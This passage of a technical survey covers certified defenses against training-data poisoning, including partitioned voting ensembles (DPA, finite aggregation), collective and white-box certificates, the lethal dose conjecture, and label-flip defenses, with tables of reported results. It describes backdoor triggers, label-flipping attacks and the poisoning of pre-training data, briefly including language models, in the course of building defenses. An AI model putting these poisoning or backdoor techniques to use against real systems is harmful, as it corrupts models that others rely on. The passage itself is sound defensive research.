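| Dataset | k | Attack size | Pointwise | Collective, whole test set | Collective, in groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 86.35% | 87.19% | 87.16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 82.46% | 83.27% | 83.85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 20 | 69.43% | 70.20% | 71.50% |
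| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 58.64% | 59.85% | 61.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 47.05% | 48.48% | 51.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.61% | 20.07% | 22.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 30.08% | 30.30% | 33.38% |

Splitting the test set into groups usually gave a better bound than solving the whole problem at once. Splitting is weaker in principle, but the solver got much further on small problems. Extra time on the whole problem helps little, because the guarantee rose only in proportion to the logarithm of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models, the best group size grew from about 75 images for small attacks to 200 for an attack of size 20. Small groups become useless against strong attacks, because a single attack can change every vulnerable prediction in the group.

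The collective certificate's gain of 4.08 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at size 10 is about as large as finite aggregation's best gain on that dataset, and it needs no extra training. Unlike finite aggregation, which enlarges the radius of individual predictions, the collective certificate leaves every radius unchanged.

Chen and colleagues emphasize the relative fall in the number of predictions an attacker can change, which was often between 5% and 30% on Bank and Electricity. The same improvements look smaller when measured as certified accuracy. Against one poisoned example on Bank with 20 models, the attacker could change 18.5% fewer correct predictions than the pointwise certificates allow, but certified accuracy rose only from 77.88% to 78.31%.

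They also compare their certificates for ordinary bagging with the random-subsample certificate of Jia and colleagues, which they rank last. Their own results don't support this ranking for larger attacks. On Fashion-MNIST with 100 models, the random-subsample certificate gives 66.60% against 10 poisoned images, while the certificates that assume the attacker knows the draws give zero. The certificates assume different attackers, because Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker can't predict the draws. Hash bagging reaches 83.16% in the same setting, even with pointwise certificates.

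### The gap for one poisoned example

Wang and colleagues measured the gap independently for DPA and finite aggregation, at an attack size of one. It was below one percentage point in every setting they tried.

| Dataset | k | Clean accuracy | Pointwise | Collective | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.75% | 95.71% | 95.71% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.15% | 67.85% | 68.79% | 0.94 |
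| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.84% | 54.82% | 55.19% | 0.37 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 88.80% | 87.61% | 87.99% | 0.38 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.56% | 53.26% | 53.96% | 0.70 |

These rows are for DPA. With finite aggregation, the largest gap was 0.96 points, on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 5. The gap generally shrank as d grew.

One poisoned example threatens few predictions, so a collective certificate can recover little. On CIFAR-10 with 50 partitions, pointwise certified accuracy at this attack size is only 2.30 points below clean accuracy, and the collective certificate recovers 41% of that gap. At an attack size of 10, Chen and colleagues' pointwise certified accuracy is about 23 points below clean accuracy. Their collective certificate recovers a smaller share, 18%, but this amounts to four points. The share probably falls because an attacker who can poison more examples has many more combinations of models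 to choose from, though an exact solution might recover more than the time-limited one. As the attack size nears its ceiling of k/2, both guarantees approach zero, and so does the difference between them.

Wang and colleagues stopped at one poisoned example because their method checks every set of buckets that an attack might reach. DPA with 50 partitions has 50 such sets for one poisoned example and about 10 billion for 10. For finite aggregation with k = 50 and d = 32, the number rises from 1,600 to roughly 3 × 10²⁵.

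### A larger gap without the black-box assumption

The voting programs restrict which models the attacker can control, but they still let a controlled model give the worst possible answer on every input at once. Chen and colleagues note that using a specific model's properties could improve the guarantee. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues do this for a single network and an attacker who flips labels in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024). Training a very wide network is equivalent to fitting a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose training conditions they can write into the integer program. The program then allows only predictions that training on some set of flipped labels would produce.

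The gap between the pointwise and collective certificates is much larger there. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation network, with 20 labelled papers and 50 test papers, the pointwise certificate covered no predictions once the attacker could flip four labels (20%). The collective certificate still covered more than 40% of predictions, right or wrong, for every graph network plotted. This is probably because flipping labels from one class to the other makes papers in the first class more vulnerable but tends to protect those in the second, so the attacker can't damage both equally.

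Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that the guarantee barely fell between some attack sizes, a plateau they could not explain. For two of the networks, for example, it fell by only 0.8 points when the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 25%. Their program needs three binary variables for each labelled example and one for each test input, and it can handle graphs only up to about the size of Cora-ML.

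## How many partitions the data can support

Finite aggregation, the run-off and collective certificates all require the defender to choose the number of partitions first, and that choice often matters more than any of the three. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 partitions to 250 raises DPA's certified accuracy against 20 insertions or removals from 19% to 34%, but lowers its clean accuracy from 70% to 56%. A larger k raises the k/2 ceiling on the radius but leaves each model less training data.

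### The lead per training example

As in the section on finite aggregation, let *g* be the winner's lead as a share of all votes, so that the radius under DPA is about k*g*/2. Each model trains on *s* = N/k examples, and *g* depends on *s*, because models with more data agree more often. Replacing k with N/*s* gives

r ≈ (N/2) · *g*(*s*)/*s*.

With a fixed training set, a prediction's radius depends on its lead in vote share divided by the number of training examples in each partition. Halving the size of each partition doubles the number of partitions, k, which increases the radius as long as the lead falls by less than half.

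Levine and Feizi's DPA experiments include cases on both sides of this line. The last column of the table is twice the median certified radius divided by k. On about half of the test images, the correct class has a lead roughly at least this large, as a fraction of the k votes.

| Dataset | k | Images per model | Accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius | Lead on half the test images |
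|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 80% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 8% |

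On MNIST, cutting the data per model by a factor of 2.5 cut the lead by a factor of 2.2, so the radius grew slightly. On CIFAR-10, going from 1,000 images per model to 200 cut the lead by a factor of nine, and the radius fell. The lead fell most steeply on the road signs, where halving the data per model cut it to a tenth. With 43 kinds of sign, each model has about 18 images of each kind at k = 50 and only nine at k = 100.

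CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions has no median radius because the vote is right on fewer than half of the test images even without poison. Some of its predictions may still have large radii. Each model is trained on 50 images, the same number as the MNIST models at k = 1,200, but the CIFAR-10 models are right 23% of the time, compared with 77% for the MNIST models. The number of partitions a dataset can support depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the dataset's size.

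A defender who cared only about accuracy would train each model on far more data. Levine and Feizi note that in 2003 the statistician Bühlmann recommended samples of half the training set for ensembles of this kind. One poisoned example would then be in the training samples of about half of the models.

### How a vote can be right when most of its models are wrong

A base model's accuracy is averaged over all images, but the vote on each image depends on how the models split on that image. Suppose 100 models sort an image into one of four classes, and each model independently picks the right class with probability 40% and each wrong class with probability 20%. Most of the models are wrong, but the right class leads each rival by 20 votes on average and wins about 99% of the time. If each model instead picks one particular wrong class with probability 45%, and the right class still with probability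 40%, the right class wins less than a third of the time, and adding more models lowers its chances further.

The MNIST ensembles, whose wrong votes are scattered, fit the first pattern, and the CIFAR-10 ensemble with k = 1,000 fits the second. If the CIFAR-10 ensemble's errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the right class would get about 232 votes and each wrong class about 85, so the vote would almost never be wrong. But the vote is wrong on 55% of the images, so on those images the models must share a preference for some wrong class.

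More accurate base models can produce a less accurate vote if they are wrong on the same images more often. In the label-flip defense on MNIST with 1,200 partitions, Levine and Feizi found that giving every model the same random seed raised the models' average accuracy from 80.77% to 82.31% but lowered the vote's accuracy from 95.62% to 94.45%.

### Every attack size has its own best k

To survive an attack of size r, a prediction needs a lead of about 2r votes, or 2r/k of the total. The table shows this requirement beside the certified accuracy of DPA on CIFAR-10. The figures come from the reruns in the finite aggregation paper, except those in the last row, which come from Rezaei and colleagues.

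| Attack size | Lead needed, k = 50 | Certified accuracy, k = 50 | Lead needed, k = 250 | Certified accuracy, k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 70.15% | any | 55.84% |
| 1 | 4% | 67.85% | 0.8% | 54.82% |
| 10 | 40% | 46.44% | 8% | 44.31% |
| 20 | 80% | 19.36% | 16% | 34.01% |
| 60 | impossible | 0% | 48% | 9.25% |

Fifty well-trained models do better than 250 weaker ones against small attacks, because the vote lead they need is modest and they reach it on more images. Somewhere just above an attack size of 10, the required lead becomes so large for 50 models that the 250 do better. The median radius is 9 for k = 50 and 5 for k = 250, so it doesn't show that k = 250 is much better against 20 poisoned examples.

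The defender therefore has to decide which attack size to prepare for and keep that decision for every input, as with the choice between plurality voting and a run-off.

### The lethal dose conjecture

If the best partition holds just enough data, the limit on robustness should depend on how much data a learner needs. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this is true of every defense, including those that don't vote. They conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, no defense with N training examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. The intuition is that once one example in n is poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so a learner can't count on seeing enough clean data.

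The formal statement concerns a single input x, whose most likely label under the true distribution is y:

- Let n be the smallest training set size at which some plausible learner predicts y with probability at least τ, where τ is a constant such as 90%.
- Then for every N and every plausible learner, an attacker can reduce the probability of predicting y to that of a random guess or less, by making on average at most a constant times N/n insertions and removals.

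The attacker knows the true distribution of the data. The word "plausible" excludes learners that ignore their training data. Without this condition the statement would be false, because a program that always answers "cat" needs no examples, is immune to poisoning and classifies every cat correctly. Because n is defined separately for each input, easy inputs can tolerate more poison than hard ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of handwritten 1s, which models usually learn more easily than 6s, 8s or 9s.

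### A case with a proof

Suppose there are ten kinds of object and ten labels, one for each kind. The learner can already tell the kinds apart but doesn't know which label goes with which kind. Wang and colleagues call this task bijection uncovering. They count a learner as plausible if swapping two labels throughout the training data also swaps them in its answers.

A learner can classify a cat well if it has seen a labelled cat, and each training example is a cat with probability 1/10. If it hasn't seen one, it can only guess among the labels it hasn't seen. The proof shows that 90% accuracy requires at least eight examples, and that the required number grows in proportion to the number of classes.

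To defeat a successful learner, an attacker first finds a label, say "truck", that the learner gives to cats at most a tenth of the time. Such a label exists because the ten probabilities add up to 1 and "cat" has more than a tenth. The attacker then swaps "cat" and "truck" throughout the training data. By the condition on plausible learners, the learner now answers "cat" for cats only as often as it used to answer "truck". The swap relabels about a fifth of the data, or 10,000 of 50,000 examples. With 100 classes, the learner would need about ten times as many clean examples and the attacker would have to relabel only a fiftieth of the data.

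Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument about two possible worlds in which x has different labels. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two worlds' data distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing a share δ of the examples on average. If δ is 1%, a learner needs on the order of 100 examples or more, and poisoning 1% of the data defeats every defense.

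### Where the conjecture is unproved, and where it fails

No one has proved the conjecture in general. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists two cases with rigorous proofs, bijection uncovering and instance memorization. In instance memorization, the labels of different inputs are unrelated, and the attacker deletes every copy of x. Wang and colleagues also claim a third case, in which the points in each class follow a Gaussian distribution.

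The Gaussian proof is incomplete because it shows only that a learner needs at least a certain number of examples, while the conjecture also requires that some learner succeed with about that many. Bijection uncovering meets this requirement, since a learner that memorizes labels succeeds after a few dozen examples. The requirement fails when two classes overlap heavily, because telling the worlds apart then takes on the order of 1/δ² examples, many more than 1/δ.

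As a simpler example, suppose that x has label A in 51% of the training examples and B in 49%, and that the learner has to name the more common label. It needs about 4,100 examples to be right 90% of the time, so with a million examples, N/n is about 244. But across all million examples, A leads by about 20,000. To defeat a learner that counts every label, an attacker therefore has to insert about 20,000 examples labelled B, or about 10,000 on average if succeeding half the time is enough. Even 10,000 is 41 times N/n. If A has only 50.1% of the labels, the multiple rises to about 410, so no single constant covers all such tasks. The conjecture as published can't be right when each example provides such weak evidence.

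This example also fits the formula for the lead per training example. DPA would have a radius of about 100 with 4,100 examples per partition, and about 10,000 with one example per partition, where every label is a vote. More data per model improves each vote here, but far too little to make up for having fewer votes.

A related result applies to accuracy over many inputs. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the training set and the test input, then corrupts a share η of the examples. Hanneke and colleagues had already shown that if some model in a class makes no errors, the best achievable error is about Vη, where V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the class is. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that if no model is perfect, the best achievable error exceeds that of the best model in the class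 by about √(Vη), up to logarithmic factors.

With n clean examples and no attack, the corresponding errors are about V/n and √(V/n). Poisoning a share η therefore does as much damage as cutting the dataset to 1/η clean examples, which is the tradeoff the conjecture describes. The theorem is consistent with the 51% example because it concerns lost accuracy, and predicting the wrong label there lowers accuracy by only two percentage points. The theorem also concerns the hardest distribution for a given η and an average over test inputs, so it doesn't establish a limit for each input separately.

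The conjecture describes an attack on a single test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* points out that the conjecture may overstate the power of an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, because poison that causes one test input to be misclassified may not affect another. Collective certificates rely on the same fact.

### From better learners to better defenses

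For tasks where the conjecture does hold, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor. If each model gets n examples, k is N/n, and if the right class leads by half of the votes, the radius is about N/(4n). Finite aggregation, the run-off and even the white-box certificates in the next section could then improve the radius only by a constant factor, although doubling it is valuable in practice. Larger gains would have to come from learners that need less data.

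Wang and colleagues tested this by changing how the base models train. They kept Levine and Feizi's network but distorted the training images with AutoAugment, a set of image transformations found by automated search. The new models matched the accuracy of the old ones with about half as many images on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as many on the road signs. A defender could then raise k until the models were only as accurate as before. At similar certified accuracy, this roughly doubled the attack size that DPA tolerated on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on the road signs.

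Those gains are larger than any from finite aggregation, but the augmentation may not explain all of them. The new models also trained with a lower learning rate, in batches of 16 instead of 128, and for 600 passes over the data on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on the road signs instead of 200. They therefore received about 24 times as many updates on CIFAR-10 and 40 times as many on the road signs. The experiment supports the claim that a better learner gives a better defense, but it doesn't isolate what made the learner better.

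Wang and colleagues used two policies on CIFAR-10. One came from a search on CIFAR-10 itself, which strictly speaking leaks information between partitions. The other came from ImageNet and gave a similar improvement, so the result doesn't depend on this leak.

Jia, Cao and Gong had built a certified defense from nearest neighbours, which labels an image by the most similar training images. Where low clean accuracy was acceptable, it tolerated much more poison than DPA. If the conjecture is right, this defense should contain a more data-efficient learner than DPA's. To test this, Wang and colleagues took its similarity measure, which compares the directions of edges in two images, and used it in DPA's base models. A model abstained when its partition had no similar image. DPA then reached about the same robustness as the nearest-neighbour defense.

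### ImageNet and the data-to-complexity ratio

Wang and Feizi also tested the tradeoff on ImageNet, a much larger task with 1,000 classes. Under their square-root rule, the networks' base width fell from 128 for a single model to 74, 64, 48, 42 and 32 for ensembles of 3, 4, 7, 9 and 16.

The table gives top-1 accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if it names the correct class, and top-100 accuracy, which requires only that the correct class be among 100 guesses. The top-100 task is much easier, and in it each base model votes for its 100 highest-scoring classes.

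| k | Images per model | One base model, top-1 | Vote, top-1 | One base model, top-100 | Vote, top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,281,167 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 427,000 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 90.92% | 92.70% |
| 4 | 320,000 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 85.71% | 91.95% |
| 7 | 183,000 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 81.20% | 88.72% |
| 9 | 142,000 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 77.33% | 86.85% |
| 16 | 80,000 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 72.27% | 83.17% |

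Using even three partitions lowers top-1 accuracy by 17 points, and three models can certify a prediction against at most one poisoned example. The loss comes mainly from training each network on less data, rather than from using narrower networks. A network of width 64 reached 50.72% when it trained on all the data and 24.02% when it trained on a quarter of it. Part of that drop may come from shorter training, since every model made 20 passes over its own data.

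The vote improves on a single base model, but by much less than on MNIST. Wang and Feizi conclude that in practice each base model needs decent accuracy. They propose the data-to-complexity ratio as a guide to the largest usable k. This is the dataset size divided by the number of examples a learner needs to get close to the target accuracy, the same N/n as in the conjecture. A defender can estimate it by training single models on small fractions of the data, without building ensembles. At k = 16, training one base model took about 0.2 hours.

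The guide is pessimistic by design because it ignores any accuracy gained by voting. For a top-100 accuracy of 90%, it suggests k = 3, but the vote still reaches the target at k = 4. For 80%, it suggests k = 7, but the vote meets the target at k = 16. The guide would be badly wrong on MNIST, where a defender who wanted 93% accuracy would reject 1,200 partitions because the base models reach only 77%, even though voting over 3,000 partitions gives 93.36%.

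The defender should measure the ratio on trusted data from a similar source, so that an attacker can't influence k.

### Poisoning overfitting

Voting also helps against attacks far beyond the certified radius. An earlier benchmark had found DPA and finite aggregation fairly effective against several practical attacks, and Wang and Feizi used a simple backdoor to investigate why. They put a black square in the centre of some randomly chosen training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They then put the same square on every test image and counted how many the model assigned to class 0.

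With a conspicuous 16-by-16-pixel square, 32 poisoned images made a single model choose class 0 for 70.27% of test images. An ensemble of 16 models did so for 22.51%, although 32 is four times the ensemble's largest possible radius. The ensemble's advantage shrank as the number of poisoned images grew, and at 128 the rates were 95.04% for the single model and 83.50% for the ensemble. With a one-pixel square, 1,281 poisoned images gave a success rate of 67.36% against the single model and 0.35% against the ensemble.

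The certificate can't explain this because it assumes that one poisoned image is enough to compromise a model, while practical attacks need many. That difference alone doesn't make voting useful. Random partitions contain about the same share of poison as the whole dataset, so if the share determined the outcome, every base model would be as badly poisoned as a single model trained on all the data. Voting helps because attacks tend to get weaker when the training set shrinks and the share of poison stays the same, an effect Wang and Feizi call "poisoning overfitting". A model trained on only a few poisoned images can memorize them without learning the general rule that a black square means class 0.

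For the one-pixel attack, the table divides the number of poisoned images by k to show how closely the result follows the number each model is trained on.

| Poisoned images per model | k | Share of the training set poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 16 | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| 240 | 16 | 0.3% | 2.13% |
| 320 | 4 | 0.1% | 4.48% |
| 427 | 3 | 0.1% | 15.45% |
| 427 | 9 | 0.3% | 16.93% |
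| 961 | 4 | 0.3% | 66.90% |
| 1,281 | 3 | 0.3% | 75.04% |

With about 427 poisoned images per model, three models and nine models were almost equally vulnerable, even though the share of poison was three times as high for the nine. The share does have some effect, since the attack succeeded only 0.52% of the time against a single model trained on the full dataset with 384 poisoned images. Souly and colleagues similarly found that attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents. If an attack needs a fixed number of examples to compromise one model, changing the vote's outcome should take about that number in each of roughly half the partitions.

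None of this is guaranteed. Poisoning overfitting depends on the learner and the attack, and Wang and Feizi expect that attackers could design poison to avoid it. They tested only a crude backdoor, though it is a fair test of DPA because DPA doesn't filter out suspicious images.

### Pre-trained features

Another way to reduce n is to start from a model that has already learned from other data. Bijection uncovering idealizes this by assuming that a perfect pre-trained network has already sorted the inputs into groups, so only the group names remain to be learned. For ten classes, n is then a few dozen examples at most, instead of the thousand or so that a CIFAR-10 model needs to reach 56% accuracy from scratch. Jia and colleagues also used pre-training to get good results from bagging with only 100 photographs per model.

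Recent work has taken this to very small training sets. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, certify classifiers built on models such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to place matching images and text close together. The attacker may arbitrarily alter a fixed number of labelled examples, and there may be only ten examples per class. Splitting so few examples among voting models leaves each with almost nothing, so Lai and colleagues use a trimmed mean instead:

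1. For each class, measure the distances from the test image to the labelled examples.
2. Discard the largest and smallest distances and average the rest.
3. Combine the average with the distance to the text of the class name, which the attacker can't alter.

A few altered examples can shift the trimmed average only within known limits, and a prediction is certified if the winning class would stay ahead under the worst shift within those limits. With five classes and ten examples of each from CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, clean accuracy was 98%, compared with 88% for an earlier certified method that ignored the class names. On Tiered-ImageNet, with three altered examples, certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 70% for the earlier method. Lai and colleagues report that their method also beats DPA on both clean and certified accuracy.

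All of these guarantees assume that the pre-training data are clean. Every base model uses the same pre-trained features, so one poisoned pre-training example could in principle change every vote, and the certified radius against an attacker who can reach that data is zero. Lai and colleagues assume that the attacker can change only the small labelled set. This is reasonable for someone who adapts a trusted model to data from untrusted contributors, but CLIP's own training pairs came from the internet, where an attacker can also post images and captions. Fine-tuned language models used as base models have the same problem.

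A defender can avoid this problem by pre-training on a curated collection that outsiders can't add to, or by using hand-designed features that involve no training data, such as the edge directions in the nearest-neighbour experiment. Pre-training a separate network on each partition would also restore the certificate, but each network would learn from only 1/k of the pre-training data.

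## Attacks that change only labels

For a developer who trusts the training images but not their labels, Levine and Feizi designed semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA), in which the base models share features learned from all the images. It works as follows:

1. Sort the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels.
2. Deal them out in that order, the first to partition 1, the second to partition 2, and so on, starting again after partition k.
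3. Train one network on all the images without labels, to turn each image into a short list of useful features.
4. Train each base model on the features and labels of its own partition.
5. Let the k models vote as in DPA.

Assigning images to partitions by their position in sorted order is safe here because the attacker can't insert images, and flipping a label doesn't change the order. One flip therefore affects only one model, and the DPA formula gives the radius in label flips. The theorem assumes that no image appears twice with different labels.

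The third step keeps the amount of computation manageable. Many semi-supervised learning methods mix labelled and unlabelled images throughout training, so each of the k models would have to process the whole training set. Levine and Feizi instead chose two methods that use the unlabelled images only at the start. For MNIST they used RotNet, which trains a network to recognize how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10 and the road signs they used SimCLR, which trains a network to match distorted copies of the same image.

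The table compares SS-DPA with ordinary DPA. The DPA radii hold for the same number of label flips.

| Dataset | k | Labels per model | One base model, SS-DPA | Vote, SS-DPA | Median radius, SS-DPA | Median radius, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 | 9 |
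| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 | none |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 | 4 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 98 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 | not tested |

The shared features help little on MNIST but much more on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 partitions, each model has about five labels per class and still classifies three quarters of the test images correctly, compared with 23% for a DPA model trained from scratch on 50 images. With 50 or 250 partitions, the median radius is at its maximum of k/2. Even with 1,000, the correct class leads by about 78% of the votes on the median image. That leaves room for a larger k, but Levine and Feizi report no results for one on CIFAR-10.

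As with pre-trained features, the guarantee disappears if an attacker can alter even one of the images used to learn them.

### Voting over random label flips

The main rival to SS-DPA also uses features learned without labels. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, consider what would happen if a defender flipped each training label at random with probability q, trained a classifier, repeated this many times and took the most common prediction. If an attacker has changed a few labels, the random flips hide most of the difference. For two classes, if a share p of the random relabellings leads to the winning class, the prediction is safe from r flips as long as

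r ≤ ln(1 / (4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q)).

With q = 0.12, the denominator is about 3.03, so certifying each additional flip requires the losing class's share, 1 − p, to be about 21 times smaller. Certifying 100 flips requires a share below about 10⁻¹³². A tighter bound that is slower to compute certifies about twice as many flips, but the probabilities are still far too small to estimate by training classifiers on random relabellings.

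Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using linear least-squares classifiers. A test image's score is then a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by a weight that depends only on the images. Because each label is flipped independently at random, the terms of the sum are independent. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that such a sum strays far from its average, then gives a lower bound on p. The certificate has no chance of error, and the defender trains each classifier only once.

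On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues certifies half of the test images correctly against up to 175 label flips, compared with 392 for SS-DPA. Both use SimCLR features, so the comparison is reasonably fair. On MNIST, the corresponding figures are below 200 and 645, but there the smoothed classifier used 30 simple statistical components of each image instead of RotNet features. Undefended classifiers do far worse than either method. On a small task of telling dogs from fish, with 1,800 training images, Rosenfeld and colleagues could change more than 99% of an ordinary network's predictions with at most 23 flips for each test image. Their smoothed classifier certified 81.3% of the test images correctly against the same number of flips.

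They also suggest that their defense covers clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images slightly but not their labels, because an image that no longer fits its label resembles a mislabeled image. The proof doesn't support this, since it assumes the images are fixed, and altering one image can change the weight of every label.

### One label per model

Levine and Feizi took partitioning to its limit in classifying handwritten 1s and 7s. They sorted the unlabelled images into two groups with a standard clustering method, then gave each of 13,007 models a single labelled image. A model gives a test image the same label as its own image if both are in the same group, and the other label if they are not. Clean accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. On the same task, Rosenfeld and colleagues reached 94.5% clean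 accuracy, and their certified accuracy against 2,000 flips was below 70%.

No learner that treats the two labels alike could certify a much larger radius. If swapping all 13,007 labels also swaps its predictions, the clean and swapped labels must have the same certified radius. No set of labels can be within that radius of both, because the clean and swapped labels lead to opposite predictions, so the radius is less than half of 13,007. This defense's weakness is that all its predictions fail together. An attacker who flips just enough labels to exceed the radius swaps the labels of both groups, and accuracy falls from 95.5% to 4.5%.

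### Counting the flips each model can withstand

SS-DPA's certificate is black-box, like DPA's, and assumes that one flipped label can change a base model's vote. This may be nearly true for a model trained on 20 labels, but it is very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000. A white-box certificate instead calculates how much poison each base model can withstand. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues introduced such a certificate for partitioned ensembles, EnsembleCert, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*.

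For each test input, EnsembleCert needs a table of how many label flips it would take to make each model vote for each class. Suppose five models classify a picture as cat, dog or deer, and ties go to the class that comes first in that order.

| Model | Vote | Flips to make it vote dog | Flips to make it vote deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | cat | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | cat | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | dog | 0 | 7 |
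| 5 | deer | 4 | 0 |

Cat wins with three votes, while dog and deer get one each. The black-box radius is one, because two changed votes could make dog win. With the table, the defender can calculate how many flips the attacker would actually need.

For dog to overtake cat, cat's lead of two has to fall by at least three, because a tie goes to cat. Each model offers the attacker a few options:

- Switching model 1 from cat to dog lowers the lead by two and takes 6 flips.
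- Switching model 2 to dog lowers it by two for 10 flips, and switching it to deer lowers it by one for 5.
- Switching model 3 to dog lowers it by two for 12 flips, and switching it to deer lowers it by one for 9.
- Switching model 5 from deer to dog lowers it by one for 4 flips.

The attack with the fewest flips switches models 1 and 5 to dog, which takes 10 flips and gives dog three votes to cat's two. For deer to overtake cat, the attacker needs at least 11 flips, to switch model 2 to deer and model 1 to dog. Since changing the prediction takes at least 10 flips, the certified radius is nine instead of one.

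This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items that fit in a bag. Here the attacker picks at most one option for each model and wants the fewest flips that lower the lead by enough. The defender can solve it by going through the models one at a time and recording the smallest number of flips that achieves each possible reduction in the lead. The work grows with the square of the number of models, and the defender repeats it for each rival class.

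The attack meant to make deer win leaves cat with one vote and dog and deer with two each, so dog would win on the tie-break. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that such cases don't affect the radius. If an attack puts one rival ahead of the original winner but a third class wins, the attack also puts that third class ahead of the original winner, so it is already counted under that class. The defender therefore only has to compare each rival with the original winner, which is much easier than checking that the rival beats every class.

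If every nonzero number in the table were one, the method would return the SS-DPA radius, so for a given ensemble the white-box radius is never smaller than the black-box one. The certificate stays valid if the defender has only lower bounds on the numbers, but the radius may then be smaller than it would be with the exact numbers.

### Which labels the attacker flips first

Filling in the table is the hard part. The method of Sabanayagam and colleagues, described in the section on whole test sets, gives exact answers for very wide networks, but it requires solving an integer program, which becomes impractical beyond a few hundred labelled examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues developed a faster method, ScaLabelCert.

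It relies on the same equivalence between very wide networks and a simpler classifier. The classifier compares the test image with each training image using the neural tangent kernel, a similarity score that depends on the network's architecture. One version of the classifier is a support vector machine, which gives each training image a weight. Normally these weights depend on all the labels, so flipping one label changes the weights of other images too. But if the machine's regularization, a penalty that stops a model from fitting individual examples too closely, is strong enough, every training image gets the same weight whatever the labels are. The score for a class is then the sum of the similarities between the test image and the training images with that label.

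With fixed weights, the best attack on a single network flips the most influential labels first. Suppose there are two classes, and seven training images contribute 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 to the prediction, for a total of 12. The prediction changes when the total falls below zero. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so flipping the label with the largest contribution lowers the total to 2, and also flipping the second-largest lowers it to −6. No single flip can change the prediction, so the certified radius is one.

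With more than two classes, relabelling an image from the winning class to a rival reduces the gap between them by twice the image's similarity, and relabelling an image from a third class to the rival reduces it by the similarity. The attacker again starts with the largest reductions. This gives the exact radius for a single network and takes as long as sorting the training images once per class. Finding the number of flips that make a network choose one particular class is harder, because that class has to beat all the others. EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds on that number, which give nearly the same result in the experiments.

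The other version of the classifier, kernel regression, fits the labels as numbers with a penalty of strength λ. It also gives each training label a weight that doesn't depend on the labels, but computing the weights requires comparing every pair of training images. For all of CIFAR-10 that would mean computing 2.5 billion similarities, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran regression without partitioning only on the small task with 1s and 7s.

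The strong regularization could lower the support vector machine's accuracy, but in cross-validation on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed competitive with weaker settings. On MNIST, the condition hardly restricted the choice of regularization.

### Does partitioning limit robustness?

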